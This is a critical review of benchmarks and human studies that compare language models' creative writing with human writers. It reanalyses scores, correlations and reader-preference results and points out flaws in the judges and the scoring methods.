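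The selected stories are much better than average, so the judge seems to work. But if developers train a model on them and repeat the process, its prose can become more ornate each time. The gains in quality may eventually shrink while the judge keeps rewarding ornament. With StoryReward as the judge, the same process could produce stories that switch between very short and very long sentences for no reason. Tutone and colleagues warn of a similar loop, in which models learn from judges that prefer machine-written text and human writing increasingly looks like a mistake.

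## What models score on each task and genre

HoWToBench ranks ten models released between March 2024 and early 2025, so its results are almost two years old. The table shows their Tree-of-Writing scores, with every task counting equally in the overall column.

| Model | Completion | Guided | Open | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 6.10 | 6.15 | 6.06 | 6.10 |
| o3-mini | 6.16 | 5.80 | 5.69 | 5.86 |
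| GPT-4o | 6.60 | 5.61 | 5.36 | 5.81 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5.55 | 5.76 | 5.43 | 5.58 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 5.43 | 5.53 | 5.33 | 5.43 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 5.44 | 5.52 | 5.31 | 5.42 |
| Doubao-pro | 5.58 | 5.24 | 5.14 | 5.34 |
| GLM-4-plus | 5.19 | 5.51 | 5.28 | 5.34 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 5.12 | 5.08 | 4.85 | 5.01 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 4.36 | 4.89 | 4.47 | 4.59 |
| **Average** | **5.55** | **5.51** | **5.29** | **5.45** |

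Average scores fall from completion to guided to open tasks, but the drop from completion to guided is only 0.04 points and depends on GPT-4o. Without that model, the average is 5.44 for completion and 5.50 for guided tasks, and six of the ten models score higher on guided tasks. The missing format branch may also add 0.1 to 0.2 points to completion scores. The results therefore don't show that completion is easier than guided writing, although Feng and colleagues see a clear difficulty gradient in them.

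GPT-4o scores 15% lower on guided tasks than on completion, and 18.8% lower on open tasks. No other model's score falls by more than 8%. Functional genres, which appear only in guided and open tasks, explain little of GPT-4o's fall. It ranks ninth of ten on both contracts and regulations, but it does well on letters, and its simple average over the functional genres is 5.43, close to its 5.48 over all guided and open tasks. GPT-4o may be unusually good at continuing someone else's text, or a GPT-4o judge may have favored its passages.

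Scores change more consistently between guided and open tasks. All ten models score lower on open tasks, by amounts ranging from 0.09 points for DeepSeek-R1 to 0.42 for Llama. This is weaker evidence than ten independent results would be, because the models all did the same tasks, and the guided and open tasks may come from different human texts.

### Scores by genre

The table gives each genre's average over the ten models, with the highest and lowest scores.

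| Genre | Average | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | 6.02 | DeepSeek-R1, 6.38 | Claude 3 Haiku, 5.47 |
| Other functional texts | 5.97 | Doubao-pro, 6.42 | Llama, 5.12 |
| Argumentative essays | 5.68 | DeepSeek-R1, 6.24 | Llama, 4.77 |
| Speeches | 5.60 | DeepSeek-R1, 6.01 | Llama, 4.83 |
| Commentary | 5.48 | o3-mini, 6.02 | Llama, 4.65 |
| Reports | 5.42 | o3-mini, 6.00 | Llama, 4.81 |
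| Poetry | 5.40 | GPT-4o, 6.34 | Llama, 4.20 |
| Prose | 5.32 | DeepSeek-R1, 6.25 | Llama, 4.33 |
| Contracts | 5.17 | o3-mini, 5.80 | Llama, 4.37 |
| Fiction | 5.07 | DeepSeek-R1, 6.08 | Llama, 4.25 |
| Plans | 5.03 | o3-mini, 5.75 | Llama, 4.26 |
| Regulations | 4.90 | DeepSeek-R1, 5.31 | Claude 3 Haiku, 4.59 |

The four lowest-scoring genres are fiction, contracts, plans and regulations. Feng and colleagues conclude that models do well in structured formats such as letters and poorly in demanding ones such as fiction, but contracts, plans and regulations are at least as structured as letters. Creative and functional genres have almost the same simple average, at 5.39 and 5.44.

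The genre averages are hard to compare because the models' fiction is compared with stories by professional authors, while their contracts are compared with sample texts. The models' average of 5.07 for fiction could reflect decent stories that were rated worse than very good ones, and their 5.17 for contracts could reflect poor contracts that were rated worse than ordinary ones.

Comparing models within one genre avoids this problem. DeepSeek-R1 scores 6.08 on fiction, 0.71 points above second-place GPT-4o, which is the largest lead in any genre. Like o3-mini, R1 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. But o3-mini scores only 5.36 on fiction, though it comes first on reports, contracts and plans, so reasoning alone can't explain R1's lead. A tie on logic counts as 8, so R1's 6.08 doesn't necessarily mean it tied with the human authors.

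Models differ most on poetry, prose and fiction, where the best scores 1.8 to 2.1 points higher than the worst. On regulations, the gap is only 0.7 points. Quality can vary more in creative genres, but part of the wider gap may come from the type of task. These genres also include completion tasks, on which the ten models' scores differ more than on guided and open tasks.

### C3EBench's newer models

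C3EBench tests 14 models, most of them from 2025, and none of them is in HoWToBench's ranking. GPT-5.2 judged all the texts.

| Model | Completion | Guided | Revision | Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4.53 | 7.89 | 7.50 | 7.37 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 4.44 | 7.79 | 7.18 | 7.51 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.44 | 7.79 | 7.42 | 7.52 |
| Grok-4 | 4.42 | 7.76 | 7.12 | 7.39 |
| GLM-4.7 | 2.62 | 7.25 | 5.43 | 7.17 |
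| Qwen3-Max | 4.32 | 7.86 | 7.71 | 7.35 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 3.99 | 7.75 | 7.05 | 7.71 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.22 | 7.33 | 7.21 | 7.45 |
| Qwen3-235B | 4.60 | 7.49 | 7.67 | 7.38 |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.74 | 6.56 | 7.05 | 6.07 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.14 | 6.14 | 6.99 | 5.65 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 3.09 | 3.64 | 5.94 | 3.51 |
| Hermes-3-Llama-70B | 1.88 | 5.55 | 4.19 | 5.28 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.44 | 5.89 | 5.85 | 5.33 |
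| **Average** | **3.71** | **6.91** | **6.74** | **6.62** |

No model reaches 5.0 on completion. GPT-5.2 is the best there according to the paper's text, but Qwen3-235B is slightly ahead in the table. Each of the four tasks has a different winner. The judge model ranks first on guided tasks but seventh on open ones, so its scores show no obvious sign that it always prefers its own writing.

Six of the leading models score between 7.75 and 7.89 on guided tasks, a range too narrow to rank them with any confidence. Large and small models differ more clearly. On open tasks, Qwen3-235B scores 7.38, the 32-billion-parameter version 6.07, and the 8-billion-parameter version 5.65.

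Llama is an exception to this pattern. The version with 405 billion parameters scores 3.51 on open tasks, compared with 5.33 for the version with 8 billion. It also does much worse on guided tasks. The cause is more likely a technical fault, such as outputs that break off too early, than the larger model being so much worse at writing.

### Why filling gaps looks easy in one test and hard in the other

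Feng and colleagues blame the low completion scores on the lack of explicit instructions. But HoWToBench's completion tasks contain equally little instruction, and the older models it tested scored about as well on them as on guided tasks. Either the tasks differ in some other way, or one of the scoring methods is misleading.

C3EBench's 200 Chinese completion tasks probably come largely from HoWToBench's 379. The article about the machine bearings is in both, and the tasks are almost the same length. The instructions average 44 characters in both benchmarks, the surrounding text averages 2,037 characters in C3EBench and 2,016 in HoWToBench, and the missing passages average 422 and 431. In Chinese, this makes the choice of missing passages a less likely explanation for the difference, even though C3EBench's procedure looks for the best-written passage in each text.

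That leaves the 150 English tasks, which can hardly account for the low scores alone. If GPT-5.2 had scored 5.55 on the Chinese tasks, the average in HoWToBench, its English score would have to be

(350 × 4.53 − 200 × 5.55) / 150 = 3.2

to produce its overall 4.53. A 3 on this scale stands for significant errors, such as breaks in logic. It is unlikely that GPT-5.2 wrote so badly in English while doing well in Chinese.

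The judging prompts are a better explanation. C3EBench's judge receives the text around the gap and rates how well the passage fits its meaning, how smooth the transitions are, and whether the wording is natural. HoWToBench's prompts leave out the surrounding text, so its judges may reward an elegant passage that doesn't fit the gap.

C3EBench's guided scores are higher than its completion scores partly because, under the guided prompt, any text that follows the outline accurately with clear logic gets a 7 or 8, while an 8 on completion requires a passage better than the author's own.

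A stricter judge alone doesn't explain the difference, because GPT-5.2 gave high scores on the other three tasks. Researchers could check the explanation by having C3EBench's judge score the completions from HoWToBench. If GPT-4o's passages then fell from 6.60 to near 4, the scoring method would be responsible. The human ratings collected for HoWToBench could also help, since the raters read the text around each gap, but the paper reports only how those ratings correlate with automatic scores, not how high they were on each type of task.

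### Longer outlines and lower scores

In HoWToBench's guided tasks, longer inputs go with lower scores. The table gives the correlations over the texts by all models.

| Correlation between | Completion | Guided | Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input length and output length | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| Input length and overall score | −0.01 | −0.44 | −0.15 |
| Input length and content score | −0.01 | −0.44 | −0.11 |
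| Input length and format score | None | −0.16 | 0.00 |
| Output length and overall score | 0.38 | −0.18 | −0.12 |

A correlation of −0.44 means that input length accounts for about 19% of the variation in guided scores (0.44² = 0.19). That is a large share, given that the scores also vary with the model, the genre and the quality of the human text. The content score falls much more than the format score as inputs get longer.

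Longer inputs also lead to longer texts. In guided tasks, each additional character of input goes with about 1.4 more characters of output. The longer texts might therefore be the real problem, since a model has more chances to repeat or contradict itself in them. A partial correlation can test this. It measures how closely two quantities x and y are related when a third, z, is held constant:

r(x, y | z) = (rₓᵧ − rₓ₂ · rᵧ₂) / √[(1 − rₓ₂²)(1 − rᵧ₂²)]

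Here the subscript 2 stands for the third quantity, z. With output length held constant, the correlation between input length and score is still −0.41. With input length held constant, the correlation between output length and score shrinks from −0.18 to −0.05. So long outputs score lower in guided tasks mainly because they tend to come from long inputs.

Genre is another possible explanation. Functional guided tasks have an average input of 553 characters, compared with 407 for creative ones. If functional texts also scored lower, longer inputs would go with lower scores even if length had no effect within either group. The correlation produced by such a difference between two groups is

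r = p(1 − p) · Δx · Δy / (sₓ · sᵧ)

where p is the share of functional tasks (179 of 456, or 0.39), Δx is the difference in average input length (146 characters), Δy is the difference in average score, and sₓ and sᵧ are the standard deviations of length and score. The paper doesn't report the standard deviations. With plausible values of 200 characters and 0.8 points, functional texts would have to score about two points lower than creative ones to produce a correlation of −0.44. In fact, the two groups' averages are almost equal, so the broad division into creative and functional texts explains very little.

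Genre could still affect the correlation. Letters score high and may need only a short outline, whereas regulations and plans score low and probably need long ones. Feng and colleagues don't calculate the correlation separately for each genre, which would be the simplest check.

The scoring could also explain the correlation. Because the trait prompts leave out the outline, a model that works 12 requirements into a story gets no direct credit for it, and fitting them in may make the story stiff or crowded. A short outline gives the model more freedom to write whatever reads well. A long outline may also come from an unusually rich human text, which is harder to match. The correlation alone can't separate these causes.

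### RAVEL: planning, reviewing and revising

All the scores so far come from texts that a model wrote in one go. Feng and colleagues built RAVEL to test what happens when a model manages the whole process. The model receives an open task from C3EBench and chooses among five actions:

1. **Outline:** plan the sections and the points each should cover.
2. **Draft:** write one section, using its points and a summary of the previous section.
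3. **Review:** rate a section from 1 to 10 and criticize it.
4. **Refine:** rewrite a section in response to the criticism.
5. **Finish:** stop and submit the text.

A section passes if the model scores it at least 8. Otherwise, the model marks it for revision. The process ends when the model stops it or reaches 50 steps.

Suppose a model plans the story about the widow and the mirror in five sections. It needs one step for the outline, five for the drafts, five for the reviews and one to finish, or 12 in total. If it gives the ending only a 6, it needs a further step to rewrite it and another to review it again, which makes 14. RAVEL's measures describe this process:

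- **Success rate** is the share of runs in which the model chooses to finish within 50 steps. The example counts as a success.
- **Trajectory efficiency** is the number of steps divided by the number of planned sections, here 14/5 = 2.8. Lower is better, and the minimum is about 2, for one draft and one review per section.
- **Refinement density** is the number of revisions divided by the number of sections, here 1/5 or 20%. The printed formula counts reviews instead, but then every careful model would have at least 100%, and Gemini 3 Pro has 2.4%.
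- **Refinement gain** is the average change in a section's rating after revision. If the new ending gets an 8, the gain is 2 points. The reported gains go up to 27.96, which is impossible in points on a ten-point scale, so they are probably percentages.

"Success" therefore means only that the model chose to stop revising. The ratings behind that choice and the refinement gain both come from the model, so a model that gives every draft an 8 will succeed quickly regardless of the story's quality.

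The table shows nine of the 14 models. The first column repeats their scores on open tasks when they wrote each text in one go, and the second gives the judge's scores for the texts they wrote with RAVEL.

| Model | One go | RAVEL | Success rate | Refinement density | Refinement gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 7.51 | 7.05 | 95.1% | 2.4% | 27.96 |
| Qwen3-235B | 7.38 | 6.94 | 89.4% | 20.5% | 0.00 |
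| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7.52 | 6.68 | 68.1% | 100.5% | 19.55 |
| GPT-5.2 | 7.37 | 6.64 | 64.3% | 17.9% | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7.45 | 6.64 | 95.7% | 26.2% | 2.18 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 7.71 | 6.48 | 58.3% | 55.4% | 0.00 |
| Qwen3-Max | 7.35 | 5.74 | 47.8% | 23.9% | 0.00 |
| Qwen3-32B | 6.07 | 5.54 | 58.5% | 105.8% | 5.54 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.33 | 1.66 | 0.0% | 18.3% | 4.60 |

Thirteen of the 14 models score lower when they plan and revise with RAVEL than when they write in one go, and the average falls from 6.62 to 5.80. The only exception is Llama-3.1-405B, whose score in one go is suspiciously low. This comparison assumes that the judge used the same prompt both times, which the paper doesn't confirm. Unfinished texts may have lowered some scores, but Gemini and DeepSeek finished almost every time and still lost 0.5 and 0.8 points.

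One likely reason is that RAVEL's drafting prompt contains only a summary of the previous section. A model writing the end of the widow's story might know that she has just looked into the mirror but not that she was ironing on the first page, so it couldn't return to the iron. GPT-5.2 also plans 15.5 sections on average, which leaves only about 100 tokens per section in a text of about 1,600 tokens, the average length of the English references for open tasks.

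Feng and colleagues praise Gemini 3 Pro for revising rarely but effectively. Its refinement density implies only about 50 revisions across 299 open tasks, with about seven sections per text, so its high gain is based on few cases. Five models have a gain of exactly 0.00. An average over many revisions would rarely be exactly zero by chance, so these models may not have re-rated their sections after revising them.

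Some success rates are also hard to reconcile with the number of steps. Qwen3-Max failed to finish in 52.2% of its runs. If all of these had reached the 50-step limit, its average over all runs would be at least 26, but the reported average is 13.1. Many of them must have ended earlier, perhaps because of a technical error. If all of Kimi-K2-Thinking's unfinished runs had reached the limit, its successful runs would have had to average about one step each.

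Even if the success rates are correct, they are a poor guide to quality. GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2 have the same judge score, although one finished 64% of its runs and the other 96%. Hermes-3-Llama-70B finished 92% of its runs and has a judge score of 4.58. Across the 13 models that finished at least one run, the correlation between success rate and judge score is 0.21.

### Swapping the planner and the reviser

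To find out which part of the process matters most, Feng and colleagues used Gemini 3 Pro in place of Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-Max for some steps. In one version, Gemini chose the next action. In the other, the Qwen model chose the actions and Gemini rewrote the sections.

When Gemini chose the actions, both success rates rose from 58.5% and 47.8% to above 95%. Qwen3-32B also needed far fewer revisions, and the refinement gain for Qwen3-Max rose from 0.00 to 21.66. When Gemini was the reviser, the success rate also improved, but the refinement gain for Qwen3-32B fell from 5.54 to −1.86. Feng and colleagues conclude that reasoning matters more than writing ability, and that a strong planner can make up for a weak writer but not the other way around.

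The success rates are weak evidence for this. The model that chooses the actions also decides when to finish, and Gemini finishes 95.1% of its own runs. Letting Gemini make that decision should raise the success rate to about 95% even if the text doesn't improve.

The refinement gains are also ambiguous, because they depend on the model that reviews the sections. A negative gain could mean that Gemini made the sections worse, or that a Qwen reviewer scored Gemini's style lower than its own. A fairer test would have readers compare the finished stories. The conclusion would be much more convincing if they preferred stories that Gemini planned and Qwen wrote over stories with those roles swapped.

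### Current leaderboards

Several leaderboards cover newer models than these two benchmarks. The four below compare models with one another or measure how well they follow rules. None of them scores texts against a human reference, so the results don't show how close models are to human writers.

**EQ-Bench Creative Writing** has each model respond to 32 prompts three times, according to LLM Stats' *Creative Writing v3*. An LLM judge scores the texts with a rubric and also compares them in pairs. The comparisons produce an Elo rating, a system from chess in which the difference between two ratings predicts how often one side wins:

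probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400))

In April 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 had an EQ-Bench rating of 2,216 and GPT-5.5 had 2,024, according to *Best LLMs for Writing*, a website that compares models. Under the Elo formula, the judge should prefer Claude's text about 75% of the time. The website attributes the ratings to "trained raters", but the judge is a language model. Surge AI, a company that supplies human ratings for AI development, says the judge is a version of Claude 3.7. It also says EQ-Bench is one of the leaderboards that fail to measure good writing. A Claude judge may favor Claude's prose, so the lead over GPT-5.5 needs confirmation from a judge that isn't a Claude model.

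**Lech Mazur's writing benchmark** is closer to CS4 because it makes the task harder by adding requirements. Each model writes 500 stories of about 400 to 500 words, and every story must include ten assigned elements, such as a character, an object, a setting and a motivation. Seven LLM judges answer 16 questions about each story, and the average is a score from 0 to 10. Epoch AI's *Lech Mazur Writing* stopped updating these scores after the August 8, 2025 version, which covers 50 models.

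The benchmark has since switched to comparing stories in pairs. The new ratings are centered on zero and depend on which models are included, so a model's rating can change even if its stories stay the same. Epoch AI therefore doesn't combine the new ratings with the older scores. A newer model rated above the others may be a better writer, but its rating doesn't measure how much models' writing has improved since 2025.

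**NC Bench**, from Novelcrafter, a company that makes software for novelists, lists Claude Opus 5.5 at 96.43% and Gemini 4 Neon at 96.39%. It covers summarizing, translating and editing as well as writing prose, and replaces LLM judges with what Novelcrafter calls objective tests. This avoids relying on a judge's taste but leaves out much of what makes a story good. Surge AI gives the example of a response that must be a poem, have eight lines and be about the moon. A forgettable poem can meet all three criteria. With scores above 96%, the benchmark also has little room left to separate the best models.

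**Arena** is the only one of the four that relies on human votes. Users compare two models' answers and pick the one they prefer. *Best LLMs for Writing* uses Arena's general text ranking, which includes many requests unrelated to creative writing. The website lists ratings of about 1,460 to 1,510. By the Elo formula, a model at the top of that range would beat one at the bottom only about 57% of the time.

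## How models compare with skilled writers when people judge

To compare models with skilled writers, researchers have people judge human and machine texts without telling them which is which. The human writers win easily in some studies and lose in others. Much of the difference comes from who the writers and readers were and how much text the researchers gave the models, which ranged from three words to an author's complete works.

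### A plot from *The New Yorker*

*Art or Artifice?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues, 2023), an early study, compared 12 *New Yorker* stories by professional writers with stories by ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3. Each model wrote one story from the plot of each *New Yorker* story, making 48 stories in all, averaging 1,400 words. Eight creative-writing experts helped devise 14 yes-or-no tests of creativity. Ten other experts then applied the tests, with three judging each story, so each test produced 36 verdicts on the human stories and 36 on each model's.

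| Test | *New Yorker* stories that passed | Best model's stories that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 91.7% (33 of 36) | 55.6% (20 of 36) |
| Originality of form | 63.9% (23 of 36) | 8.3% (3 of 36) |
| All 14 tests | 84.7% | 30% |

The models did worst on the form of the story, which the plot didn't supply, and they rarely came up with an unusual one. For example, a writer could tell the story of the widow and the mirror as a series of shopping lists that shrink from food for two to food for one, but a plot summary wouldn't suggest that form.

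The experts agreed only moderately on individual tests (a kappa of 0.41) but more closely on how many tests a story passed (a Pearson correlation of 0.69). The comparison also favored the human writers, because a magazine had selected and edited their stories.

### A premise and five student writers

Gómez-Rodríguez and Williams (2023) reached a very different result the same year in *A Confederacy of Models*. They asked for stories about an epic fight between a pterodactyl and Ignatius J. Reilly, the hero of John Kennedy Toole's comic novel *A Confederacy of Dunces*, in Toole's style. They chose this premise because models were unlikely to have seen such a story in training. Twelve models wrote five stories each, averaging 379 words. Five creative-writing students wrote one story each, and ten other students scored all the stories on ten criteria worth ten points each.

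GPT-4 averaged 80.2 points, Claude 74.4, the student writers 70.1 and Bing Chat 69.5. The students scored highest for creativity, at 8.0 against GPT-4's 7.6. More than half of GPT-4's lead over the students came from two criteria specific to the task, the epic genre (8.1 against 4.9) and the combat scene (8.5 against 6.3). The students may have written good comic stories that weren't very epic.

The lead is also uncertain. The scores had a standard deviation of 17.4 for the human stories and 7.3 for GPT-4's. If each average is based on ten ratings, the standard error of the difference is

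√(17.4²/10 + 7.3²/10) = 6.0

so a gap of 10.1 points could be chance. Even this calculation treats the ratings as independent, although they cover only five human stories.

Both studies tested GPT-4. On average, it passed less than a third as many tests as the *New Yorker* authors, and at best slightly more than a third, but it scored higher than the students. The shorter stories may have helped it against the students, but the choice of human writers probably mattered more. In the near tie that Tutone and colleagues reported in August 2026, the human writers were users of a Reddit forum, also an easier standard than *The New Yorker*.

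### Three cue words

The choice of judges can matter as much as the choice of writers. In a 2025 conference paper, *Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models*, Ismayilzada, Stevenson and van der Plas gave 60 people and 60 models three words, such as "stamp", "letter" and "send". They asked for a creative story of at most five sentences that avoided the obvious plot, in this case posting a letter. The human writers were ordinary people from an online platform, not professionals.

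The experts were two psychology graduate students with creative-writing experience. The other judges were three LLMs and 96 people from the same platform. The table shows their average creativity ratings out of 5 and how often they correctly identified whether a person or a model had written a story.

| Judges | Human stories | Machine stories | Correct about the author |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.58 | 2.33 | 94% |
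| Lay readers | 2.45 | 3.65 | 81% |
| LLM judges | 2.41 | 4.26 | 71% |

To see what each group rewarded, the researchers measured how much each story differed from the others on the same three words:

difference(s) = [1/(n − 1)] × Σ [1 − cos(s, s′)]

The sum covers the other n − 1 stories, and cos measures how similar two stories are in meaning, where 1 is the closest match. The experts gave higher ratings to stories that differed more from the rest, while lay readers and LLM judges rated those stories lower. Lay readers and LLM judges also favored stories with more distinct words.

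The amount each group read may explain part of this. The experts read all 431 stories, whereas each lay reader rated only about 14. The phrase "in the heart of the" appears 33 times in the machine stories, while no five-word phrase appears more than twice in the human ones. A reader may find the phrase atmospheric in one story but tiresome after ten.

The experts preferred amateur writers to models, but there were only two experts, and they usually recognized the machine stories, which could have lowered their ratings. The machine average also includes models as small as one billion parameters, so the best models may have done much better.

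### An author's complete works

For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) recruited 28 writers from leading American Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programs in creative writing. The writers and the models each wrote up to 450 words in the style of a famous author, such as Han Kang or Salman Rushdie. Both received 20 sample excerpts, a description of the author's style, and a detailed account of what happens in an original passage they hadn't seen.

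In the first experiment, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro were given only this prompt. In the second, the researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors, leaving out the passages used in the test. The MFA writers and 516 college-educated general readers compared human and machine excerpts in pairs, and no writer judged their own work.

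The paper reports odds ratios, which make the preferences look larger than they are. If readers choose the machine text with probability p, the odds ratio here is

OR = [p/(1 − p)] / [(1 − p)/p] = [p/(1 − p)]²

so p = √OR / (1 + √OR). The prompted models' odds ratio of 0.13 for writing quality among MFA readers sounds like an eightfold preference for the human texts. It means that these readers chose the machine text about 27% of the time. The table converts all the results in this way.

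| Machine text chosen | Style, MFA readers | Quality, MFA readers | Style, general readers | Quality, general readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted models | 29% | 27% | 51% | 57% |
| Fine-tuned models | 74% | 58% | 80% | 70% |

When models were only prompted, MFA readers clearly preferred the human excerpts, while general readers slightly preferred the models' prose. After fine-tuning, both groups preferred the models' excerpts, partly because fine-tuning removed many clichés. Pangram, a program that detects machine-written text, flagged 97% of the excerpts from prompted models but only 3% of those from fine-tuned models.

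The MFA readers modestly preferred the fine-tuned models' prose, with a 95% interval of about 52% to 63%. The result depends on only 30 machine texts, because each fine-tuned model contributed one excerpt, which the researchers paired with three human ones. General readers barely agreed with one another about quality in either experiment.

More importantly, the task was imitation. Fine-tuning had trained each model to do what the test required, which was to turn a summary into a passage in one author's style, whereas the human writers had to put aside their own style. Mirowski, Wedin and colleagues (2026), in *Fabula*, note that writers find style imitation contrived because they mainly want to develop their own voice. The models beat skilled writers' imitations of Han Kang and the other authors, whose original passages served only as a guide to style and were not included in the quality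 vote.

### Stories of several thousand words

A 450-word excerpt doesn't need a coherent plot or an ending. *Towards A “Novel” Benchmark* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested 500 longer stories, half in English and half in Chinese. The English stories average about 6,300 words. The human-written stories included winners of the O. Henry Award and the Lu Xun Literary Prize, as well as ordinary web stories.

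GPT-4o and LongWriter, a model built for long texts, wrote stories from a title or a brief instruction. GPT-4o also wrote some stories from only an outline of a human story, much as in HoWToBench's guided tasks. Eight readers with a background in the arts rated the stories from 1 to 5 without knowing who had written them.

| Score | Prize winners | Ordinary human stories | GPT-4o, human outline | GPT-4o, title or instruction | LongWriter |
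|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall, English | 4.60 | 4.08 | 3.65 | 2.91 | 2.50 |
| Overall, Chinese | 4.69 | 4.03 | 3.19 | 2.24 | 1.76 |
| Grammar, English | 4.90 | 4.83 | 4.86 | 4.83 | 4.73 |
| Variety of language, English | 4.46 | 4.18 | 3.39 | 2.78 | 2.61 |

The models' grammar was as good as the human writers', but their language was much more repetitive. Giving GPT-4o a human outline closed about half of the gap between its stories and the average human story in both languages. The stories without an outline cover more genres, so the outline may not account for the whole improvement. Still, a test that gives a model someone else's plot probably overstates its writing ability.

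The readers also marked well and badly written passages. In the machine stories, the good passages were mostly in the first 40% to 60% of the text, while the human stories stayed good throughout. Wang and colleagues attribute the decline partly to later chapters repeating earlier ones. LongWriter's stories declined in the same way as GPT-4o's, even though LongWriter wrote each story in one go and GPT-4o wrote chapter by chapter, which might encourage repetition.

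In an English story of average length, the decline would begin after roughly 2,500 to 3,800 words. Most texts in HoWToBench would end before that point, so its scores could fail to reflect this weakness at all.

### Reader tests in 2026

The best-known recent comparison is a *New York Times* quiz from March 2026, which FlowingData (2026) credits to the journalists Kevin Roose and Stuart A. Thompson. Readers chose the passage they preferred in each of five pairs, where one short passage was by a well-known author and the other by Claude Opus 4.5. *[Hot take] Problems with AI prose*, a blog post about the quiz, lists the results.

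| Human passage | Preferred the human | Preferred Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Hilary Mantel, *Wolf Hall* | 56% | 44% |
| Elizabeth Bishop, "The Fish" | 52% | 48% |
| Ursula K. Le Guin, *A Wizard of Earthsea* | 51% | 49% |
| Cormac McCarthy, *Blood Meridian* | 50% | 50% |
| Carl Sagan, *The Demon-Haunted World* | 35% | 65% |

Claude's average is 51%, but it falls to 48% without the Sagan passage, which is science writing rather than fiction or poetry. Chakrabarty and colleagues report an overall 54% for Claude among more than 86,000 readers, perhaps from a later count. The quiz is less conclusive than its many readers make it look, because it has only five pairs of passages and replacing one passage could change the winner.

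The quiz also gave Claude a big advantage. According to the instructions quoted in *AI or Humans?* (mleddy, 2026), the AI chose each human passage and then wrote its own version, so it had the whole human text to work from, which HoWToBench never allows. The human passages were also cut from longer works, while Claude's only had to work as single paragraphs. Mantel's lines on how a man gains power by concealing himself mean more to someone who has followed her main character for hundreds of pages.

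Close reading doesn't settle which passages are better. The blog post praises Le Guin's line "To light a candle is to cast a shadow" because readers have seen this happen. Claude's counterpart, "A fever brought down will rise again somewhere", relies on a rule of magic that nobody has explained. But a commenter on the same post admired Claude's counterpart to Mantel's passage, in which a man writes letters with several meanings, and found several meanings in the passage itself.

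*Bot or not*, also from 2026, was more carefully controlled. Researchers at Villanova University had 1,682 adults each read one of six short stories, three by human authors and three by ChatGPT on similar themes. They told each reader that a person or an AI had written the story, sometimes falsely. Readers found the ChatGPT stories better and more absorbing, but rated any story higher when they believed a person had written it. In separate experiments, readers did no better than chance at telling whether a person or ChatGPT had written a story, and those who said they knew a lot about fiction did no better than others.

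Mistaken beliefs about who wrote a text can't fully explain why readers sometimes prefer machine writing. In *What do "which is A.I.?" quizzes tell us?*, Read suggests that people taking blind quizzes may choose the text they think is human and guess wrong, which could explain some of the *Times* results. But in *Bot or not*, which used false labels, readers preferred the ChatGPT stories even though the labels told them who had supposedly written each one. The lay readers in the cue-word study usually recognized the machine stories and still rated them higher.

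Read's other objection, which is harder to dismiss, is that a side-by-side quiz tests chatbots on something close to their training, since developers train them on people's choices between two answers. Novelists need a different skill because they have to satisfy someone who keeps reading.

### Have models caught up on short pieces?

There is fairly strong evidence that models can match skilled writers over a few hundred words when general readers judge. These readers were split almost evenly between Claude and famous authors, and they slightly preferred the prose of prompted models from 2024 to that of MFA writers. Current models are much stronger in general, although being better at coding or mathematics doesn't guarantee better fiction.

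The evidence that a model's prose can satisfy trained readers comes mainly from fine-tuned models, so it doesn't show that an ordinary chatbot's prose does. When models were given ordinary prompts, these readers chose the human excerpts almost three times out of four. All the tests with trained readers described here used models from 2024 or earlier, so the results may understate what a model such as Claude Fable 5.2 can do.

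Length is the clearest remaining difference, although the best evidence for it also comes from older models. *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored below 8% on a test of whether a mystery stays unresolved, while a model trained for writing books reached 32.2%. A detective story has to delay its answers, whereas a chatbot usually helps by giving them quickly. But the scores come from automatic tests, so they don't show how much readers mind when a mystery is resolved early.

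There is less evidence on originality. The 8.3% pass rate for original form comes from 2023, and most later studies either gave the model the content or asked for very short texts. In the *Times* quiz, Claude responded to passages whose ideas came from other people. None of this shows whether a current model can come up with a story idea that a good editor would consider new.

Variety is easier to measure, but the measurements need care. *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (2026) compares how predictable a model finds its own continuation of a story and the professional author's. The human continuations, from sources such as *The New Yorker*, are far less predictable. However, a model's average surprise at human writing has two parts:

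surprise = the writing's own unpredictability + the model's errors in predicting it

The second part is never negative and is zero for text the model samples from its own unaltered predictions. Human writing can therefore look more surprising than the model's even if human authors are no more varied.

A recognizable style isn't necessarily a flaw, since readers value a distinctive voice in a novelist. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) shows that the strongest models can often name the company whose model wrote a text, but they can also identify some human authors. The problem with a chatbot is that millions of people use the same one, so a habit that would be charming in one writer's books can turn up in many people's texts.

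### A design that could decide it

A better test would give published authors and current models the same short premise and have each write new stories at several lengths, such as 500, 2,000 and 8,000 words, without seeing one another's work. If the models did well at 500 words but fell behind at 8,000, length would be the likely cause, since the premises, writers and readers would be the same. Including both prompted and fine-tuned models would show how much the results depend on fine-tuning.

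The number of stories matters more than the number of readers. If readers would choose the model's story in 58% of pairs, as MFA readers did with the fine-tuned models, a study needs about 300 independent pairs to have an 80% chance of distinguishing this from an even split. Thousands of votes on five pairs can't make up for having too few stories. Using many authors also keeps the result from depending on a few unusually good or bad ones.

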